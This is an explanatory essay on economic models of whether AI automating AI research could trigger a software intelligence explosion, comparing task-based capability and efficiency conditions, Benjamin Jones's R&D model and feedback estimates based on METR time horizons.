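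A forecaster who ignores quality and counts only additional copies is still guessing, because they assume that a more capable AI researcher is worth exactly as much as the old one. Hardly anyone who has worked with both a weak and a strong language model would accept that assumption. In Forethought's calculation, it means setting c to 0.5, which gives a final r of 0.3 and rules out acceleration across the whole range.

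The choice of model may affect a forecast as much as any number in the model. AI Futures Project's new model pushed back the expected date of full coding automation by three to five years, mostly because it represents automated research differently, not because of new evidence about AI. Kokotajlo considers it the best available model of an intelligence explosion, but he trusts its forecast of when automation arrives more than its forecast of what happens afterward.

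## Models that separate what AI can do from how cheaply it does it

To convert quality into copies, a forecaster needs to know how many extra copies equal a given gain in quality, and nobody has measured this for AI research. Tadepalli avoids much of this conversion by dividing research into tasks and asking, for each one, whether an AI system can do it at all and, if so, how much of it the system gets done with a given amount of computing. Extra copies don't help with a task the system cannot do, as the comparison of first-year students with Alec Radford illustrated.

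### Research as a set of tasks

Improving a language model involves cleaning data, writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. In this model of AI research, people can do all of these tasks and AI systems can do some of them. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the research output that one unit of computing produces on those tasks. The number of people and the stock of chips are fixed, and the chips only run AI researchers, not training or experiments.

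A large surplus of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another, because the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1. Let α be capability, L the human staff, and X the AI labour that the chips supply, measured in researchers. If the laboratory assigns everyone where they help most, research output is

R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The formula holds while people work only on tasks that AI cannot do. Once α exceeds X/(L+X), AI labour is spread so thinly that some people go back to working on automated tasks, and R equals L + X. The table sets σ to 0.61, Tadepalli's main value, and gives research output as a multiple of what the human staff would produce alone.

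| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times the staff | AI labour 1,000 times the staff | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 207 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 959 | about 134,000 |

If people still have to do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour makes research only about six times as productive. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the parts of a process that do not improve limit the whole. Greater capability also helps little without more AI labour. If AI supplies ten times as much labour as the human staff, raising the share of tasks it can do from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing, because the same chips have to cover more tasks.

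### The headcount ratio as one of two conditions

Research output, R, then goes into the standard law of progress, with A for the general level of AI technology and δ as the constant:

growth rate of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

Suppose that efficiency grows as A^η and that the share of tasks left to people shrinks as A^(−μ). AI labour then grows as A^η. The ceiling that human tasks place on research, L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), rises as A^(μ/(1−σ)). In the long run R can grow only as fast as the slower of the two, so a software intelligence explosion requires both

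λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

Tadepalli calls the left-hand sides the efficiency returns and the capability returns. If we measure technology by running efficiency, η is 1 and the efficiency condition becomes λ/β > 1, which is the familiar requirement that r > 1.

Earlier models needed only this condition because they assumed that AI already did all the research. If people still do part of it, a forecaster who looks only at r has checked one of two requirements and will overstate the case for an explosion. Smarter AI helps meet the other requirement, the capability condition, by taking over work that no number of its predecessors could do. Forecasters can assess this condition without knowing how many extra researchers a given improvement in ability is worth, but they need data on how quickly the human share of the work shrinks.

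### Efficiency returns close to the threshold

As in the estimates of r, Tadepalli divides one growth rate by another. Efficiency grows by 0.92 log points a year and research labour by 0.86, based on staff growth at leading AI companies, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to sustain the next doubling.

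The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates that disagree widely. The last column of the table divides each one by 0.86.

| What the estimate measures | Growth per year (log points) | Weight | Efficiency returns from this estimate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to run a model at a fixed score on science questions | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing needed to train a language model to a fixed performance | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
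| Computing needed to train an image classifier to a fixed performance | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| The part of training progress that does not depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

Only the top row concerns running a model, which determines the supply of AI researchers. Hans Gundlach and his co-authors inferred that figure from the falling prices of open-weight models between April 2024 and November 2025, after subtracting the effect of hardware improvements. The same group also produced the lowest figure, and attributed nearly all of the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to changes that help more in larger training runs.

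Such changes might bring little further progress if hardware stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when there is enough training compute to exploit them, so capabilities eventually stall on a fixed stock of chips. More hopefully, they also suggest that laboratories may have discovered methods suited to large runs because they kept building larger runs, and could look for methods suited to small ones if they had to. In that case the 0.09 is weak evidence about an intelligence explosion. Leaving it out and sharing its weight between the other two training estimates would raise the efficiency returns to about 1.24.

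### Time horizons as a measure of capability

Nobody has a complete list of the tasks in AI research. Anthropic has come closest. It sorted its own model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it published only totals. Tadepalli instead uses time horizons, which come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for a task at which the agent should succeed half the time.

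To convert a time horizon in hours into the share of tasks AI can do, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and none that is longer, then looks at how working time divides between short and long tasks. In human completion times for 96 of METR's tasks, tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the total hours, and tasks longer than eight hours for 37%. Doubling the horizon from four hours to eight would therefore halve the work left to people. A Pareto curve fitted to the long tasks has an index of 1.31, which implies a slightly larger effect, with each doubling of the horizon automating about 60% of the remaining human work.

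The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 log points a year. Part of this growth came from larger training runs, which would stop on fixed hardware, and Tadepalli credits software with 46% of it. The capability returns are then

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86)

or 3.45 with unrounded inputs. On these figures, each doubling of cumulative research cuts the human share of tasks by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the ceiling on research output about elevenfold.

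The apparently wide margin depends on a curve fitted to very few long tasks. Only 15 of the 96 take more than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5. Fitting the curve to all tasks longer than one hour lowers the index to 0.52 and the capability returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero, so that research moves only as fast as its slowest task, has nearly the same effect. Making both changes lowers the returns to about 0.5, and the condition fails.

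Horizon growth may also slow. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts that the slower pace will return once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of compute spending. Threefold growth would still give capability returns of about 2.0 if software's share of the growth stayed the same.

Task length may not capture what makes research hard. METR's tasks have automatic scoring and a clear scope, and they need little outside context. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study coped with days of engineering but failed at judgement. A good researcher may need only a few minutes to decide to abandon an idea. If people still have to make such short but difficult decisions, a growing time horizon will make it look as if AI has taken over more research than it has.

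### How often both conditions hold

Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of the inputs from ranges meant to span the published evidence.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from history, not from the conditions an explosion would create. Comparing the rows is more informative. A forecaster who checked only the headcount-style ratio would find an explosion in 56% of the draws, seven percentage points more than the model's 49%. The difference is modest because efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80% of draws, so capability is seldom the limiting factor.

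Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

Both returns have the growth of research labour, 0.86, as their denominator, so the problems with counting people affect both conditions. If average staff quality, measured in ordinary researchers, had fallen by 0.1 log points a year as companies expanded, effective labour would have grown by 0.76, and the returns would be 1.21 for efficiency and 3.9 for capability. Counting experiment compute as a research input lowers both returns. With Ho and Whitfill's combined growth rate of 1.15, efficiency returns fall to 0.80, below the threshold, and capability returns fall to about 2.6.

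### Better work on the same task

Dividing research into tasks does not fully remove the exchange rate between quality and quantity, because Tadepalli still counts better work on a task as efficiency. This is reasonable for tasks like fixing faults, but harder to defend for choosing a research direction, which is also a task people can do. Once AI can do it at all, in the model, a thousand mediocre choices can substitute for one inspired choice, which is the assumption Tadepalli set out to avoid.

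The efficiency data also cover this kind of improvement poorly. They record how quickly the cost of reaching a fixed score falls, but not how much a researcher who far exceeds that score is worth. So if excellent work speeds progress much more than cheap, adequate work does, 0.92 understates the growth of efficiency as the model defines it.

Tadepalli's model defines capability as the share of human tasks that AI can do, so capability cannot rise above 100%. An AI that chooses experiments far better than any person appears only as a cheaper worker, and Tadepalli acknowledges that the model has no separate place for such superhuman research taste. But in AI Futures Project's model, better research taste could cause an explosion even if the measured data did not meet Tadepalli's efficiency condition.

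If labour and compute are as hard to substitute for each other as one estimate in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* implies, leaving out experiment compute makes an explosion look easier than it may be. Tadepalli describes the model as a theory of what AI labour can contribute, not a complete account of compute.

In this model, the human share of tasks can become arbitrarily small but never reaches zero. Some experts expect nearly full automation within a few years, and Tadepalli says their scenario needs a different model. If AI could do every task, the human ceiling would disappear, and so would the capability condition, leaving only the efficiency condition, as in the standard model.

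### The marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that people should ask how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what becomes scarce when intelligence is plentiful. He calls this the "marginal returns to intelligence". In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) works out an answer for research in general. His model also separates tasks that machines can do from those they cannot. A laboratory spends a fixed budget on people and machines at given prices, and the model shows how much faster the laboratory progresses if the machines get better at their present tasks, take on new ones, or both.

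Making machines 1% more productive at their present tasks speeds up progress by 1% times their share of research spending. In American research as a whole, about a third of spending goes to things other than labour, so a 1% improvement would speed up progress by at most about a third of a percent. Larger improvements help proportionally less, because the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck.

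The table applies Benjamin Jones's formula to his main example. Machines start with half the tasks and a third of the spending, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. The entries are multiples of the initial pace of progress.

| Gain in machines' productivity at their tasks | No new tasks | A quarter of human tasks automated | 90% of human tasks automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
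| 10 times | 1.7 | 2.5 | 14 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.4 | 59 |
| Unlimited | 2.25 | 4.0 | 225 |

Even if machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they do now, research would be less than 2.5 times as fast. If AI can improve only half of those tasks, because the rest need telescopes, centrifuges and buildings, the limit falls to 1.44 times. To speed up progress tenfold, AI must take over roughly half of the tasks that people now do, however productive it is. An AI that does 60% of the human tasks would need to be about 100 times as productive as today's machines, while one that does 80% would need to be only about ten times as productive.

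Benjamin Jones takes the 0.5 partly from a 2019 study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They looked at how the output of research teams varies with the people in them, across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. In every field, strength in one input did not fully make up for weakness in another, and 0.5 was typical. Jones also notes that inverting the matrix for one of his large statistical analyses would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, but economics has not sped up by nearly as much.

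The example shows how little an extreme improvement in one task can achieve. It is a weaker guide to what smarter AI researchers could achieve, because statistical software never became able to choose the question or interpret the answer. When an AI system gets better at reasoning, it may become more productive at its present tasks and capable of new ones. In the table it would move both down and to the right, and the returns to its intelligence depend mostly on how far right it moves. Benjamin Jones accepts that superintelligence could speed up progress enormously in fields made up almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design. AI research is partly such a field, but its experiments need computing power.

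He proposes using benchmarks to measure the current state of a field. PaperBench, for example, breaks the replication of 20 machine learning papers into 8,316 tasks that can be graded separately, and the best AI system in the original study could do 21% of them. Most benchmarks report an average score, which can mislead in research if one failed step ruins the project. Experimenters could measure how severe the bottlenecks are by varying the effort on single tasks and recording the effect on the whole project.

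### Is today's feedback strong enough?

Tadepalli's conditions describe where progress would eventually lead, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI already improves research enough for progress to keep accelerating on its own. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI built from many benchmarks. In their rough calibration, training efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so the return to research effort is 1. Multiplying training efficiency by 2.7 (one log point) adds about 6.5 points to the index. For the feedback to sustain itself, each additional index point must therefore raise research effort by about 15%.

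Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point in a model's score raises engineers' productivity by 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI. Anthropic's engineers later reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point, which gives the whole feedback loop a strength of a little under 0.6, below the threshold of 1. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also note that labour is only part of research, so a gain in labour productivity overstates the gain in research effort.

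However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the entire fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the gain would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to be growing. As evidence that AI has become more useful in research, they cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Their conclusion that the feedback is too weak applies to the whole period since early 2025 and is much weaker evidence about late 2026.

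They outline another way to estimate the effect of capability, again by converting it into copies. An older study of the trade-off between training a model longer and running it more implies that each point is worth 16% to 35% more copies. Doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so it would be worth between one and two doublings of copies. Forethought's figures for better thinking, 1.2 and 2.0, are almost the same. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the exponent behind the 16% to 35% combines two studies of different tasks and different generations of models.

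On this approach, the effect of smarter AI also depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. With a return to research effort of 1, that share would have to be at least half for the feedback to sustain itself, even at the most favourable exchange rate between quality and copies. At the least favourable rate, the feedback would fall just short of sustaining itself even if the entire budget were spent this way. Without data on the share, we can't tell whether the feedback would sustain itself, even if we assume the most favourable rate.

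If AI were cheaper to run, the extra AI labour could add to the feedback, but an experiment at METR suggests that this effect is weak at present. Agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors' time on this task costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% of improvement. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run. If they are typical, the agents had run out of ideas they could find, and more of the same labour was a poor substitute for a better researcher.

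Feedback can also strengthen and then fade. AI might become excellent at one part of model training, such as making low-level code run faster, while people still have to improve the rest. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Once it has, further gains in that skill no longer speed up AI progress, and an acceleration that looked self-sustaining turns out to be temporary.

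*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reduces AI self-improvement to a single reproduction number, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. When the number is above 1, small improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next. The model implies that a laboratory can cross this threshold before anyone notices an acceleration, and that rapid progress can happen without crossing it. Like r, the reproduction number can combine the effects of more, faster and better researchers without separating their contributions.

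Two members of Cunningham's group, in a note for METR (2026), call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure how greater AI capability affects the rate of algorithmic progress. To measure this effect, Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial of how much more productive researchers become with more capable AI. A laboratory could, for instance, give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, with the same computing budget, and compare their progress. Repeating the trial with extra copies of the older model would show how many copies are needed to match the progress made with the newer one.
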